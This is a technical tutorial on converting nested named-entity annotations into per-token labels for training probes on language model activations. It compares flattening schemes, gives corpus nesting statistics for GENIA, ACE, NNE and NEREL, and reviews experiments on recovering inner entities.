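# Turning nested and overlapping named-entity annotations into per-token labels for probes

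## Nested entity names, token labels and probes

Named-entity recognition is the task of finding names in a text, such as those of people, organisations and places, and classifying them by type. Each occurrence of such a name is an entity mention. Annotators record a mention by marking a span, which is a run of consecutive tokens (for now, words and punctuation marks) with a type. In *Learning Nested Named Entity Recognition from Flat Annotations*, Rozhkov and Loukachevitch (2026) write a span as a triple (i, j, t), where i is the first token, j is the last token and t is the type. In "Marie lives in Hong Kong", an annotator would mark (1, 1, person) and (4, 5, place).

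Names often contain other names. The organisation name "Bank of China" contains the name of a country, and "University of Washington" contains the name of a state. Finkel and Manning gave both examples in *Nested Named Entity Recognition* (2009), where they complained that their field had almost entirely ignored the inner names. They blamed practical obstacles, since most corpus designers had annotated only the outermost entities and the usual sequence models could not represent one name inside another. Some corpora do keep the inner names, and in one collection of Spanish and Catalan newspaper text, nearly half of all entities are inside another entity. Two spans are nested when one lies wholly inside the other. Spans can also overlap without either containing the other, and some mentions have a gap in the middle.

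Nesting makes such a corpus harder to use for studying a language model. Researchers commonly study a model with a probe, a small classifier they train on the model's internal activations. A probe usually needs one label for each token, but when spans overlap, a token can have more than one. Converting the spans into token labels is called flattening. There are several ways to do it, they give different labels for the same text, and the choice limits what the probe can show.

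### BIO and IO labels

The standard token labels are older than the interest in nested names. In *Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning* (1995), Ramshaw and Marcus set out to find simple noun phrases such as "the third quarter". They tagged each word I if it was inside a phrase, O if it was outside, and B if it opened a phrase that came directly after another one. Unlike brackets, these tags don't have to match up in pairs, so almost any sequence of them yields a valid set of phrases.

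Several variants followed, and Tjong Kim Sang and Veenstra compared seven of them in *Representing Text Chunks*. In the variant now generally called BIO in entity work, the first token of every span gets a B, whatever comes before it. The entity type is added to the end, so the first token of an organisation's name is labelled B-ORG and the rest are labelled I-ORG. IO labels drop the B and mark only inside and outside, so they can lose the boundary between adjacent spans. For example, in the phrase "in Hong Kong Monday", from the same paper, "Hong Kong" and "Monday" are separate noun phrases. BIO labels the last three words B, I, B, while IO labels them I, I, I. This often doesn't matter for a probe, which is usually used to test whether a token belongs to a place name, not where the name begins.

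Neither version can represent nesting. Muñoz-Ortiz, Vilares and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Named Entity Recognition as Single-Pass Sequence Labeling*, give the example "president of the US", a mention of a person that contains a mention of a country. BIO works only if each token belongs to a single entity, and "US" belongs to two. *A Multi-way Parallel Named Entity Annotated Corpus for English, Tamil and Sinhala* (2024) lists this as the main drawback of flat schemes, but explains that BIO remains common because richer schemes require more annotation effort and more training data.

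The limit did not cause problems for Ramshaw and Marcus, because they had already removed the nesting. They kept essentially only the innermost noun phrases, those with no other noun phrase inside them. BIO tags can encode either innermost or outermost spans, and name corpora that use this kind of tag mostly keep the outermost.

### How a probe uses the labels

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general setup for probing. An original model f processes a text x and produces a representation f_l(x) at layer l. A separate classifier g is then trained to predict some property z from that representation, while f stays frozen.

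Probes for entity names usually classify one token at a time. At token i, the language model produces an activation vector h_i, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the flattened annotation supplies a label z_i. The simplest probe is linear. It computes one score per class, W h_i + b, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the sum of −log p(z_i | h_i) over all tokens. Popovič and Färber (2024) built part of their system this way in *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, with a classifier that maps one hidden state to one BIO label.

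A softmax makes the class probabilities at each token sum to one, so raising the probability of ORG lowers the total probability of the other classes. A separate yes-or-no output for each class gives each its own independent probability, so a token can be both an organisation and a place. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) uses both approaches in its probing set-up, with cross-entropy where each item has one label and binary cross-entropy where it may have several.

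Language models split many words into several tokens, so a probe needs a rule for which token carries the word's label. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the first token to represent the whole word. Whatever the rule, labels and vectors must match one to one. *DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018), a software system for this sort of analysis, formally requires every hypothesis about the model to be expressed as one value per input symbol. It codes an annotation type as 1 where the annotation is present and 0 elsewhere. For the nested brackets in ((1+2)), it uses one signal for the outer pair, another for the inner pair, and a combined signal that accounts for depth.

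A probe's score depends on the classifier g and the probing dataset as well as on the model, and even a high score doesn't establish that the model uses the information. Belinkov is therefore wary of how researchers commonly interpret scores, taking a high one as a sign that the property is present in the activations in a readable form and a low one as a sign that it is absent or unusable. Flattened labels are part of the probing dataset, so changing the flattening method can change the score even if the model stays the same.

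### A name with three spans

The following annotation is invented and comes from no corpus. The name is "University of New South Wales Press", six tokens long, and it has three spans:

- the publisher, type ORG (organisation), tokens 1–6
- the university, type ORG, tokens 1–5
- the state, type GPE, tokens 3–5

GPE stands for geopolitical entity, a place with a government. The token "New" would need I-ORG for the publisher, I-ORG for the university and B-GPE for the state, but BIO allows only one label per token. The table shows the IO labels that each main flattening method produces.

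| Scheme | University | of | New | South | Wales | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost span | ORG | ORG | ORG | ORG | ORG | ORG |
| Smallest covering span | ORG | ORG | GPE | GPE | GPE | ORG |
| Type signal, ORG | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Type signal, GPE | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Depth signal, level 1 | ORG | ORG | ORG | ORG | ORG | ORG |
| Depth signal, level 2 | ORG | ORG | ORG | ORG | ORG | O |
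| Depth signal, level 3 | O | O | GPE | GPE | GPE | O |

An outermost span is one that no other span contains, which here is the publisher. The smallest-covering-span rule gives each token the type of the shortest span that covers it. Keeping only the innermost spans, those that contain no other span, would give different labels. The state is the only innermost span here, so "University", "of" and "Press" would be labeled O.

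A type signal is a yes-or-no value for whether any span of a given type covers the token. A depth signal holds the spans at one nesting level. Levels are counted here from the outside; counting from the inside would give the same three rows in reverse order.

Another option is the joined label, which combines a token's labels from all the depth rows into one, so "New" becomes ORG+ORG+GPE. Straková, Straka and Hajič (2019) label text this way in *Neural Architectures for Nested NER through Linearization*. In their example, "the US Federal District Court of New Mexico", the word "New" has I-ORG and B-GPE together as a single class. They note the disadvantage of a large growth in the number of classes.

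### Invisible distinctions

Flattening can be treated as a function F that takes a set of spans and returns labels. If two different annotations S and S′ of the same text satisfy F(S) = F(S′), the scheme erases the difference between them.

Suppose a second annotator marks the publisher and the state but forgets the university. The outermost row and both type signals stay the same. The smallest-covering-span row does too, because "University" and "of" now take their ORG from the publisher. Only the depth signals change, with the state moving from level 3 to level 2 and leaving level 3 empty. Under the first three schemes, the university is therefore a hidden span, meaning an annotated span that nobody can recover from the labels. If the annotator instead forgets the state and keeps the university, only the outermost row stays the same. The boundary in "Hong Kong Monday" was a small case of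 the same problem, since it can be recovered from BIO labels but not from IO labels.

The activations depend on the text and not on the annotation, so two annotations of the same text with identical token labels produce identical pairs of vector and label, and therefore the same trained probe with the same score. A bigger probe or a better layer does not help. The activations may well encode the distinction between the two annotations, but the experiment gives no evidence for or against this.

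Research on entity taggers includes a measure similar to this test. In *Learning to Recognize Discontiguous Entities*, Muis and Lu (2016) define a model's ambiguity as the average number of mention combinations that share one encoding. In *Labeling Gaps Between Words* (2017), they prove that every combination of mentions has exactly one encoding in their scheme, but note that several combinations can share an encoding.

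Six tokens allow 21 different spans, so there are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, different sets of spans of a single type. A type signal over six tokens has only 64 possible values, so on average 32,768 sets share each value, though nearly all are sets no sensible annotator would mark.

### Missing information and false negatives

Flattening can cause two problems that need different fixes. The labels can lose a distinction that the annotation had, or they can contain false negatives, where a token gets a label that is wrong for the question being studied.

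Suppose a researcher trains a probe for place names on labels from the outermost row. Every token of the publisher's name is labelled "not a place", including "New South Wales", but the same three words are labelled as a place in a sentence about moving to New South Wales. Training pushes the probe towards "place" in one sentence and away from it in the other. In testing, correctly detecting the state inside the publisher's name counts as an error. The smallest-covering-span row moves the problem to another type, because it labels "New South Wales" as "not an organisation" in the middle of an organisation's name. The type signals don't mark the university as a separate entity, but they create no false negatives here, since every token of the university still has a 1 for ORG.

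The best evidence for distinguishing the two harms comes from trained entity taggers. In *Recognizing Nested Entities from Flat Supervision*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) took three corpora with nested annotation and removed all but the outermost spans from the training annotations, leaving no labeled nested names. They then trained models to classify every possible span as an entity type or as no entity. The standard procedure treats every unlabeled span as a negative example, including "New York" inside "New York University". A second version skipped any span inside a labeled entity during training.

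They scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found). With one of their three classifiers, on the ACE 2004 corpus, F1 for spans inside entities was 9.1% under the standard procedure, 40.9% with skipping, and 86.2% with training on the full nested annotation. Skipping therefore closed about 32 points of the 77-point gap without any new annotation, which suggests that false negatives caused that part of it. The remaining 45 points are roughly the effect of the missing examples. The split varies between classifiers; with another of the three, skipping raised F1 only from 7.7% to 21.2%.

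These models classify whole spans using a fine-tuned language model, so applying the result to a token probe on a frozen model is an inference. It seems reasonable, because a wrong negative label enters the loss in much the same way. Rozhkov and Loukachevitch found a similar collapse in Russian news text, where a model trained only on outermost spans reached 3.84% F1 on inner names.

There is less evidence from frozen models. In *ToMMeR*, Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small probe on the early layers of language models to find mentions of any type. The probe scores spans, not single tokens. The training data had no labels for nested mentions, so after a first round of training the researchers added mentions the probe had found, to reduce false negatives. Missing labels also affected testing. Across 13 benchmarks, the probe averaged 88.2% recall but only 29.8% precision against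 the official annotation. Precision was above 90% when judged by a language model, whose judgements the researchers checked against human ones. Nesting explains only part of that difference, because precision was still 24.8% on GENIA, a corpus of biomedical abstracts that does label nested names. Much of the shortfall must therefore come from kinds of mention that the annotators never set out to label.

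Popovič and Färber probed language models on a corpus that labels all four words of "New York Film Festival" as an event. The models process text from left to right, so the activation at "York" cannot reflect the words "Film Festival", and the sensible reading at that point is a place. Popovič and Färber expected a token classifier to miss the event label there, and took the type of a whole span from its last token. For GPT-2 XL on that corpus, token-by-token classification reached 64.41% F1, compared with 79.36% when they combined it with a second probe that detects spans. They did not measure how much of the difference came from names inside names. Some of it certainly had other causes, since a token classifier can also break up a flat name by giving its words different types.

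## Measuring the nesting in a corpus before flattening it

The effect of flattening depends on the corpus. When few spans share tokens, every method produces nearly the same labels. Otherwise, the loss depends on which entity types lie inside which others, and how deeply. Published nesting figures are only a rough guide, because researchers count nesting in different ways and use different versions of the same corpus. Annotators also leave some inner names unmarked on purpose, and no flattening method can recover them.

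### Corpora with nested annotation

GENIA consists of 2,000 molecular biology abstracts, about half a million tokens. Its 36 entity types include proteins, DNA, RNA, viruses and kinds of cell, and a catch-all called "other name". In *Recognising Nested Named Entities in Biomedical Text*, Alex, Haddow and Grover (2007) give "CIITA mRNA" as an example of nesting, where the whole string is labelled RNA and "CIITA" is labelled DNA.

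In *NNE*, Ringland, Dai and colleagues (2019) annotated the Wall Street Journal articles in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English text. They marked names, dates and amounts, as well as the parts of dates and amounts. For example, "40 miles" is a quantity that contains a number and a unit. They also tried to annotate each token consistently, so "Toronto" is a city even inside "University of Toronto". Much of the nesting in NNE doesn't involve names, and numbers and units make up about a third of the spans at the second level.

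NEREL, the corpus that Rozhkov and Loukachevitch used, consists of Russian news texts and has 29 types.

The ACE corpora come from Automatic Content Extraction, a US research programme. The English part of the Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE 2004 Multilingual Training Corpus* (2005) has 451 files and 157,953 words, mostly from broadcast news and newswire, with some translated text and telephone conversations. ACE 2004 and ACE 2005 use the same seven entity types: person, organisation, location, facility, weapon, vehicle and geopolitical entity.

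The table uses counts from Ringland and colleagues for the three English corpora and from Rozhkov and Loukachevitch for NEREL. The nested share is the number of mentions below the top level divided by the total number of mentions.

| Corpus | Text | Types | Mentions | Share nested | Deepest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENIA | 2,000 abstracts | 36 | 92,681 | 17.4% | 4 |
| ACE 2005 | 464 documents | 7 | 30,966 | 24.2% | 6 |
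| NNE | 2,312 articles | 114 | 279,795 | 57.6% | 6 |
| NEREL | Russian news | 29 | 56,011 | 20.2% | 6 |

A corpus's maximum nesting depth is a poor guide to its typical depth. NNE has six levels, but only four of its 260,386 spans are at the sixth, and 1.6% are at levels four to six. In NEREL, 83.4% of the inner entities are at level two, and only 3.5% of all entities are deeper.

### Names, phrases and pronouns in ACE

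The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Entities* (2006) defines a mention as any reference to an entity, whether by name ("Joe Smith"), common noun ("the guy wearing a blue shirt") or pronoun ("he"). A probe for persons trained on all ACE mentions therefore targets any reference to a person, not just names.

Annotators record an extent and a head for each mention. The extent is the whole noun phrase, including any prepositional phrases and relative clauses. The head is the main noun, or the full name if the phrase is built around a name. For example, "the president of Ford" is a person mention whose head is "president", and it contains an organisation mention, "Ford".

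Long extents produce deep nesting. One worked example in the guidelines, "Pope, 54, a retired U.S. Navy officer from State College, PA", has seven mentions on four levels, and three of the mentions refer to the same man. Keeping only the outermost extent labels every word as part of a person, including the name of the town. Using heads removes most of the overlap, since the phrase about the officer then marks only the word "officer", but "U.S." is still inside "U.S. Navy".

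Two mentions can also have exactly the same extent. In "20 angry men and women", annotators mark two person mentions with the same first and last word, one headed by "men" and the other by "women". Both become the same triple of start, end and type, and software that stores spans as a set will silently merge them. This leaves fewer spans to flatten than there are mentions in the original files.

The rules for a name inside a name are less predictable. Under MUC-6's *Guidelines That Pertain to All Three TYPEs*, written for a 1990s information-extraction competition, annotators did not tag names inside a longer proper name. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *EDT and Metonymy Annotation Guidelines* (2003) kept that rule for ACE, stating that "Names are atomic", so "The New York Times" contains no separate mention of New York.

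The worked examples in the Linguistic Data Consortium's 2006 guidelines, a version from around the time of ACE 2005, are inconsistent about nesting inside names. They mark a mention of the US inside "The US navy", but no mention of a place inside "University of Minnesota", "Philippines Olympic Committee" or "San Francisco 49ers". Ringland and colleagues describe ACE as having nested mentions only inside common-noun phrases and never inside names, which fits the last three examples but not "The US navy".

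Under the Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Entities* (2008), the same sentence about the navy no longer has an inner mention. The 2008 rules depend partly on grammar. Annotators mark "Pakistani" inside "the Pakistani army", which counts as a common-noun phrase, but they don't mark "Pakistan" inside "Pakistan Supreme Court", which counts as a name. ACE 2004 had its own version of the guidelines, listed as version 4.2.6 in the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Annotation Tasks and Specifications*, so the rules from other years may not apply to it.

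These conventions create false negatives in a probe's labels even before flattening. If annotators followed the 2006 examples, a type signal for places would be 1 on "US" in "the US navy" and 0 on "Minnesota" in "University of Minnesota". NNE labels the equivalent token, "Toronto", as a city. A probe trained on one corpus and tested on the other would score lower because the conventions differ, even if the activations encoded both places equally well.

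A string search gives an estimate of the problem. The search takes every string that annotators marked as a place anywhere in the corpus, looks for those strings inside organisation names, and counts how many matches have their own place span. Rozhkov and Loukachevitch used a similar search to create extra training labels, and in one variant reduced Russian words to their dictionary forms so that different grammatical cases would match. Some matches will be wrong, such as "Washington" in the name of a foundation that honours George Washington, so a sample is worth reading.

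### Why published shares disagree

Papers can report different shares of nested names for the same release of a corpus. In *Recognizing Nested Named Entities in GENIA corpus*, Gu (2006) counted 97,876 entities in GENIA version 3.02, of which 16,672 (17.0%) either contained another entity or were inside one, although Gu's abstract gives 16.7%. Alex and colleagues reported that, in the same version, 18.61% of entities were inside another and 16.95% contained another.

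These figures are inconsistent. An entity in the middle of a three-level name both contains another entity and is inside one, so adding Alex and colleagues' two percentages would count it twice. The share of entities that contain another, are inside one, or both must therefore be between 18.61% and 35.56%, and Gu's figure is below that range. Alex and colleagues merged the subtypes of protein, DNA and RNA and converted coordinated names to a common format, but there is no evidence on whether either step accounts for the difference. Ringland and colleagues' counts give a third total, 92,681 mentions, and a third share, 17.4%. An exact figure requires a count from the copy of the corpus that will be used.

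Other differences come from which entities are counted as nested. The share of entities inside another is often higher than the share that contain one, because a single name can contain several others. Alex and colleagues also studied a corpus of 217 papers on protein interactions, in which the most common nesting is a fusion containing two proteins. In that corpus, 12.02% of entities were inside another and 8.27% contained one.

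Counting sentences instead of mentions can reverse a comparison between corpora. ACE 2005 is more nested than GENIA by mention (24.2% against 17.4%) but less nested by sentence. Ringland and colleagues found nesting in 9,533 of GENIA's 18,546 sentences (51.4%), compared with 4,266 of 12,548 in ACE 2005 (34.0%). GENIA has about five mentions per sentence and ACE 2005 about two and a half, so a GENIA sentence has more chances to include a nested one.

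Spans with several types cause a smaller discrepancy. In NNE, "1993" can be both a date and a year, which makes two mentions but one span. The corpus has 279,795 mentions on 260,386 distinct spans, and 118,525 of those spans are at the top level. Subtracting the top-level spans leaves 57.6% of mentions or 54.5% of spans as nested. The percentage for mentions is higher because each extra type on a span like "1993" counts as another nested mention.

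Code that tests for containment can misclassify these coinciding spans. Rozhkov and Loukachevitch define an entity as inner if some other entity starts no later and ends no earlier. Taken literally, that definition makes two coinciding spans both inner and leaves no outer span. Requiring the container to be strictly longer avoids this.

The share of nested entities can also vary between parts of a corpus. Rozhkov and Loukachevitch describe 21% of NEREL's entities as nested, which matches the training set (9,340 of 44,680), but the share is 17.2% in the development set and 18.0% in the test set. A probe's test score therefore depends slightly less on inner names than it would if 21% of the test entities were nested.

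### Which types contain which

A single percentage doesn't show whether the nesting involves the entity types a probe is meant to detect. Alex and colleagues listed the ten most common nesting patterns in GENIA, after merging the subtypes. The last column of the table shows whether each pattern remains in the version of GENIA that most later research uses, which keeps only five types: protein, DNA, RNA, cell line and cell type.

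| Outer type | Inner type | Position of the inner name | Count | Survives with five types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| other name | protein | start | 3,614 | no |
| DNA | protein | start | 907 | yes |
| protein | protein | start | 856 | yes |
| protein | protein | end | 661 | yes |
| other name | DNA | start | 546 | no |
| other name | other name | end | 541 | no |
| cell type | cell type | end | 470 | yes |
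| DNA | DNA | end | 351 | yes |
| other name | virus | start | 326 | no |
| other name | lipid | start | 262 | no |

"Other name" is the outer type in 5,289 of the ten patterns' 8,534 cases, or 62%. Removing that type removes most of the common nesting, which is the main reason five-type GENIA is so much flatter than the original. In the preprocessed version that Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues used, more than 99% of entities were either flat or nested only once. A paper that reports results on "GENIA" may therefore have used a version with far less nesting than Gu or Alex and colleagues reported.

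The reduction also raises the share of nested cases in which the inner and outer names have the same type, from 34% to 72% (2,338 of the 3,245 surviving cases in the table). Merging subtypes can add to this share, since one kind of protein inside another becomes a protein inside a protein. Type signals don't show same-type nesting, such as the university inside the publisher's name.

The position of the inner name matters when the language model processes text from left to right. In 6,511 of the 8,534 cases (76%), the inner name comes first, as in "IL-2 promoter", a DNA entity that begins with a protein name. As with "York" in "New York Film Festival", the activation at "IL-2" cannot depend on what follows, but outermost labeling still marks the token as DNA. A low probe score on such tokens could come from the left-to-right processing rather than from a weakness in how the model represents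 DNA.

### Filtering types before flattening

When researchers reduce a corpus to fewer entity types and also flatten it, the order of the two steps can change the labels. Suppose "TNF-alpha levels" is an "other name" containing the protein "TNF-alpha", and the researcher wants to drop "other name" and keep outermost spans. If they drop the type first, the protein becomes an outermost span and keeps its label. If they select outermost spans first, only the "other name" remains, and dropping it leaves both words labelled O.

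Alex and colleagues give a longer example from GENIA, "tumor necrosis factor-alpha (TNF-alpha) messenger RNA levels". The full string is labeled "other name", everything except "levels" is labeled RNA, and two proteins are labeled inside that. The table shows the outermost labels without their B and I prefixes.

| Order of steps | tumor necrosis factor-alpha | ( | TNF-alpha | ) | messenger RNA | levels |
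|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop "other name", then take outermost | RNA | RNA | RNA | RNA | RNA | O |
| Take outermost, then drop "other name" | O | O | O | O | O | O |
| Keep only proteins, then take outermost | protein | O | protein | O | O | O |

Filtering by type before taking the outermost spans keeps every span that the opposite order keeps, and sometimes more. Let K(S) be the spans in S that have one of the types to keep, and let O(S) be the outermost spans in S. Any span in K(O(S)) is also in O(K(S)), because if nothing in S contains it, nothing in the subset K(S) can either. The extra spans in O(K(S)) are those of a kept type that are contained only in spans of dropped types.

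The difference is large in GENIA, where the table of common nestings includes 4,160 cases of an "other name" containing a protein or a DNA. Flattening first would turn those proteins and DNAs into O unless a container of some kept type also covered them, producing false negatives like those for "New South Wales" inside the publisher's name. These would not trigger an error message, since the output is a valid sequence of BIO labels. The GENIA data for a 2004 shared task, usually called JNLPBA, also has only outermost entities, so a researcher who starts from that release can't choose the order.

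Innermost spans have the same problem in the other direction. Gu gives the example of a DNA region, "human immunodeficiency virus type 2 enhancer", that contains the name of a virus, which is not one of the five types. Selecting innermost spans first leaves only the virus, and filtering then removes it, so the DNA region has no label. Filtering first keeps the DNA label.

Type signals do not depend on the order if the researcher computes them from the full annotation, because each signal uses only the spans of its own type. Depth signals do depend on it, because dropping "other name" moves the RNA in the table from level two to level one and so changes the target of a probe for "level two".

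The rule also applies to filters on attributes other than entity type. To build a probe for names from ACE, a researcher might remove pronouns and common-noun phrases. Flattening to the outermost extents first would keep "the president of Ford" and discard the nested "Ford". The filter would then delete the longer phrase as a common-noun phrase. Filtering first removes only the longer phrase and keeps "Ford".

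### Counts to make before choosing a scheme

After filtering, a few counts on the remaining spans show how much annotation each flattening method would lose. The next table gives these counts for the invented name "University of New South Wales Press", which has three spans, one each for the publisher, the university and the state.

| Count | Result |
|---|---|
| Spans inside another span | 2 of 3 |
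| Spans containing another span | 2 of 3 |
| Tokens covered by more than one span | 5 of 6 |
| Tokens covered by more than one type | 3 of 6 |
| Type pairs, each span with its nearest container | ORG in ORG: 1; GPE in ORG: 1 |
| Spans at levels 1, 2 and 3 from the outside | 1, 1, 1 |
| Spans inside another span of the same type | 1 of 3 |

The span counts show how many entities a method could hide, but a probe trains on tokens, so the token counts better reflect its training data. They should cover exactly the tokens that get a label in the experiment. If only the first piece of each word is labeled, the counts should exclude the other pieces.

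It also helps to run two candidate methods and count the tokens they label differently. In the example, the outermost span and the smallest covering span give different labels for "New", "South" and "Wales", which are half of the tokens. If two sets of labels differ on 2% of a corpus's tokens, the accuracy of any fixed set of predictions can differ by at most two percentage points between them. F1 for a rare type can change by much more, and so can the predictions once the probe is retrained on the other labels.

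When measuring nesting, the better denominator is usually the number of tokens inside at least one span, because most tokens in ordinary text are outside every entity and including them makes nesting look negligible. Including them can also distort other measures, such as annotator agreement. Ringland and colleagues combined each token's types into one label and compared the labels from their four annotators. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.907 over all tokens but 0.832 over tokens that at least one annotator had placed inside a mention.

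Type pairs show whether the nesting affects the probe's target. A researcher studying places needs to know how many place names are inside organisations and how many are inside other places, but can ignore numbers inside amounts. The count can use only the nearest container, as in the table, or all containers, which would count the state as inside an ORG twice. The nearest container is better for describing the structure, but counting the place names that the outermost rule would relabel requires the type of the outermost container.

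The counts by level show whether there are enough examples to train and test a probe at each depth. NNE has plenty of spans at level three (31,573) but only 327 at level five. The counts should be separate for training and test data. They should also be separate for each type within a level, because more than half of NNE's level-three spans could be numerals and multipliers, which provide little information about names.

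Same-type nesting needs its own count because the other figures can miss it. If most of the nesting is proteins inside proteins or organisations inside organisations, a corpus might have many nested spans but few tokens with more than one type. The outermost span, the smallest covering span and the type signals would then give almost identical IO labels, but their agreement would not show that the inner names had survived.

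## Keeping one span per token: the outermost or the innermost

The simplest way to flatten an annotation is to delete spans until no token belongs to more than one. Most researchers keep the outermost spans, and a few keep the innermost. Either choice produces an ordinary BIO file but loses part of the annotation.

### The outermost rule

*Methods for Recognizing Nested Terms* (2025), an earlier paper by Rozhkov and Loukachevitch, defines the outermost spans formally. If N is the full nested annotation, the flat version is

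F = {e ∈ N : no e′ in N satisfies e ⊂ e′}

In code, the rule takes four steps:

1. Remove the entity types that the experiment will not use.
2. Sort the remaining spans by their first token. Where two spans start at the same token, put the longer one first.
3. Go through the list in order, keeping a record of the furthest token that any span has reached. Keep a span if it ends after that token, and otherwise drop it.
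4. Write B and the type on the first token of each kept span, I and the type on its other tokens, and O everywhere else.

Step 3 works because every span earlier in the list starts no later than the current one. Any earlier span that also ends no earlier than the current one contains it. For "University of New South Wales Press", the sorted list is the publisher (tokens 1–6), the university (1–5) and the state (3–5). The code keeps the publisher and drops the other two, because both end before token 6.

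If two spans cover the same tokens, step 3 keeps whichever comes first, so the sort needs to break ties by a fixed order of entity types. Otherwise, the labels will depend on the order of the annotations in the file. If two spans overlap but neither contains the other, step 3 keeps both, and step 4 needs another rule for the tokens they share.

The best-known use of the outermost rule is the JNLPBA shared task, a 2004 competition in biomedical entity recognition. As Kim, Ohta and colleagues explain in *Introduction to the Bio-Entity Recognition Task at JNLPBA*, the organisers reduced GENIA's 36 types to five and removed all embedded entities. They wanted "a simple linear sequential analysis problem", which the sequence models of the time could handle. The training data had 51,301 entities in 2,000 abstracts, and the test data had 8,662 in 404. The best of the eight systems reached 72.6% F1.

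As a side effect, the organisers kept a single span over lists such as "T- and B-lymphocyte", which names two kinds of cell. A probe trained on these labels would therefore learn to label some instances of "and" as part of a cell type.

Comparing counts gives a rough idea of how much the rule removed. Alex and colleagues counted 34,813 proteins in the same version of GENIA with its nesting intact, while the competition's training data has 30,269. About 4,500 proteins (13%) are missing, along with about 10% of DNA mentions, 9% of cell types and 6% of cell lines. These are estimates because Alex and colleagues also changed the format of coordinated names.

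The same counts suggest that the organisers removed the unwanted types before they selected outermost spans. The most common nesting patterns that Alex and colleagues list include 6,038 proteins inside an "other name", a DNA entity or another protein. Selecting outermost spans first would have removed all of these and left fewer than 29,000 proteins.

Under the outermost rule, the labels don't record the names inside a longer name. For example, "IL-2 promoter" includes the name of a protein, but its tokens are labeled only B-DNA and I-DNA. Alex and colleagues mention a common argument for the rule, that the longest names carry the most information, including that of the names inside them, but this holds only for the text itself.

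### What the rule hides and what it gets wrong

The outermost rule hides every inner span, so the damage depends on how often a type appears inside other names. Rozhkov and Loukachevitch give counts for NEREL's training data. Organisations (2,001), professions (1,820), countries (1,773) and cities (634) are often inside another entity. Laws, diseases, crimes, awards and religions never are. The rule would therefore remove many positive examples for a country probe and none for a disease probe. (The counts by type add up to 8,513, not the 9,340 inner entities that the paper gives for the training set, so they are approximate.)

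The outermost rule also turns the tokens of an inner place, such as "New South Wales" inside the publisher's name, into negative examples for "place". If the same place appears alone elsewhere, the probe gets some correct examples of it. But Zhu and colleagues found that in CoNLL 2003, a widely used corpus of Reuters news stories with flat labels, abbreviations such as "NY" and "LA" appeared only inside longer names, such as those of sports teams. Under the outermost rule, every "LA" in such a corpus is a negative example for "place".

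Nested entities are easy to overlook in a corpus published with flat annotations. Zhu and colleagues had three experts add the missing inner names to the CoNLL 2003 test set, following the original guidelines, and found that 11.3% of its sentences contained nested entities.

CoNLL 2003 also has a problem that adding the inner names does not solve. Its sports reports often use a city's name for its team, and the guidelines then require the label "organisation", although the same word is a place inside the team's full name. A model trained on the flat labels may recognise "Dallas" inside "Dallas Cowboys" but label it an organisation, because "Dallas" often had that label elsewhere in the training data.

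### An experiment on Russian news

Rozhkov and Loukachevitch measured how the outermost rule affects a trained tagger. They deleted the 9,340 inner spans from NEREL's training set, leaving 35,340 outermost ones, and kept the full annotation for testing. Their tagger, Binder, uses a fine-tuned Russian language model and compares every possible span in a sentence with a short description of each entity type. During training, it treats every unlabeled span as a negative example.

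They then tried three repairs that need no new annotation:

- **Substring matches.** If a name that was annotated somewhere in the training data also appears inside a longer name, add it there as an inner entity.
- **Corrupted entities.** Replace one word of each long name with a nonsense string, so that "Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia" becomes "Ministry of Foreign Affairs of klr". Train a model on these sentences, run it on uncorrupted ones, and use its predictions as extra labels.
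- **Excluding doubtful spans.** If a span inside an entity matches a known name, leave it out of the loss, so that it counts as neither positive nor negative.

The table gives F1 on the test set.

| Training data | All entities | Inner | Outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost spans only | 76.59% | 3.84% | 83.28% |
| With doubtful spans excluded | 76.82% | 5.43% | 83.01% |
| With substring matches | 76.70% | 21.36% | 83.05% |
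| With corrupted entities | 77.81% | 25.92% | 82.39% |
| With all three repairs | 77.89% | 26.37% | 82.54% |
| Full nested annotation | 85.81% | 65.48% | 83.95% |

When trained without inner spans, the tagger found almost no inner entities, while its score on outer entities fell by less than one point. The failure is hard to see in the overall score of 76.59%, since only 18% of the test entities are inner ones. In *Simple yet Powerful*, Rojas, Bravo-Marquez and Dunstan (2022) criticize nested-entity research in general for this problem, arguing that a model can get a good overall F1 from flat entities alone.

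The inner scores are probably a little too low. With full annotation, the overall F1 is higher than both the inner and the outer F1, which would be impossible if the two parts were scored on matching sets. This happens because Rozhkov and Loukachevitch sorted the annotated entities and the predicted entities into inner and outer separately. Suppose a tagger finds "United Kingdom" but misses the ministry whose name contains it. The country is an inner entity in the annotation but an outer one among the predictions, so it counts as correct overall and as an error in both the inner and outer scores. This cannot explain a difference as large as that between 3.84% and 65.48%, but it makes small differences between inner scores harder to interpret.

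Only 1,488 of the 6,458 substring matches in the training data (23%) were real inner entities, and they covered 17% of the inner entities there. For countries, 83% of the matches were right, compared with 60% for organisations and 3% for persons. A surname that appears alone in one sentence will match inside a full name in another, where annotators usually did not mark it separately. A researcher who has only outermost labels could recover some countries this way, but the method is unsuitable for people.

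When a match had the same boundaries as a real inner entity, its type was correct 98.9% of the time. Reducing words to their dictionary forms produced far more matches, 120,420, but only about 0.5% of them were right.

The full combination of repairs scored only 0.45 points higher than corrupted entities alone, which is less than the combination's standard deviation across runs (0.94). Rozhkov and Loukachevitch also compared all their variants on the test set. They describe the best result as closing 40% of the gap to full annotation, but they got that figure by dividing the best score (26.37%) by the full-annotation score (65.48%). Measured from the starting score of 3.84%, the repairs closed about 37% of the gap.

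Rozhkov and Loukachevitch also prompted two language models with 32 billion parameters to find nested entities. Given five examples, the better model reached 5.78% F1 on inner entities. When they used the trained tagger to find outer entities and a language model to find the entities inside them, the best F1 on inner entities was 20.24%. They note that larger models might do better.

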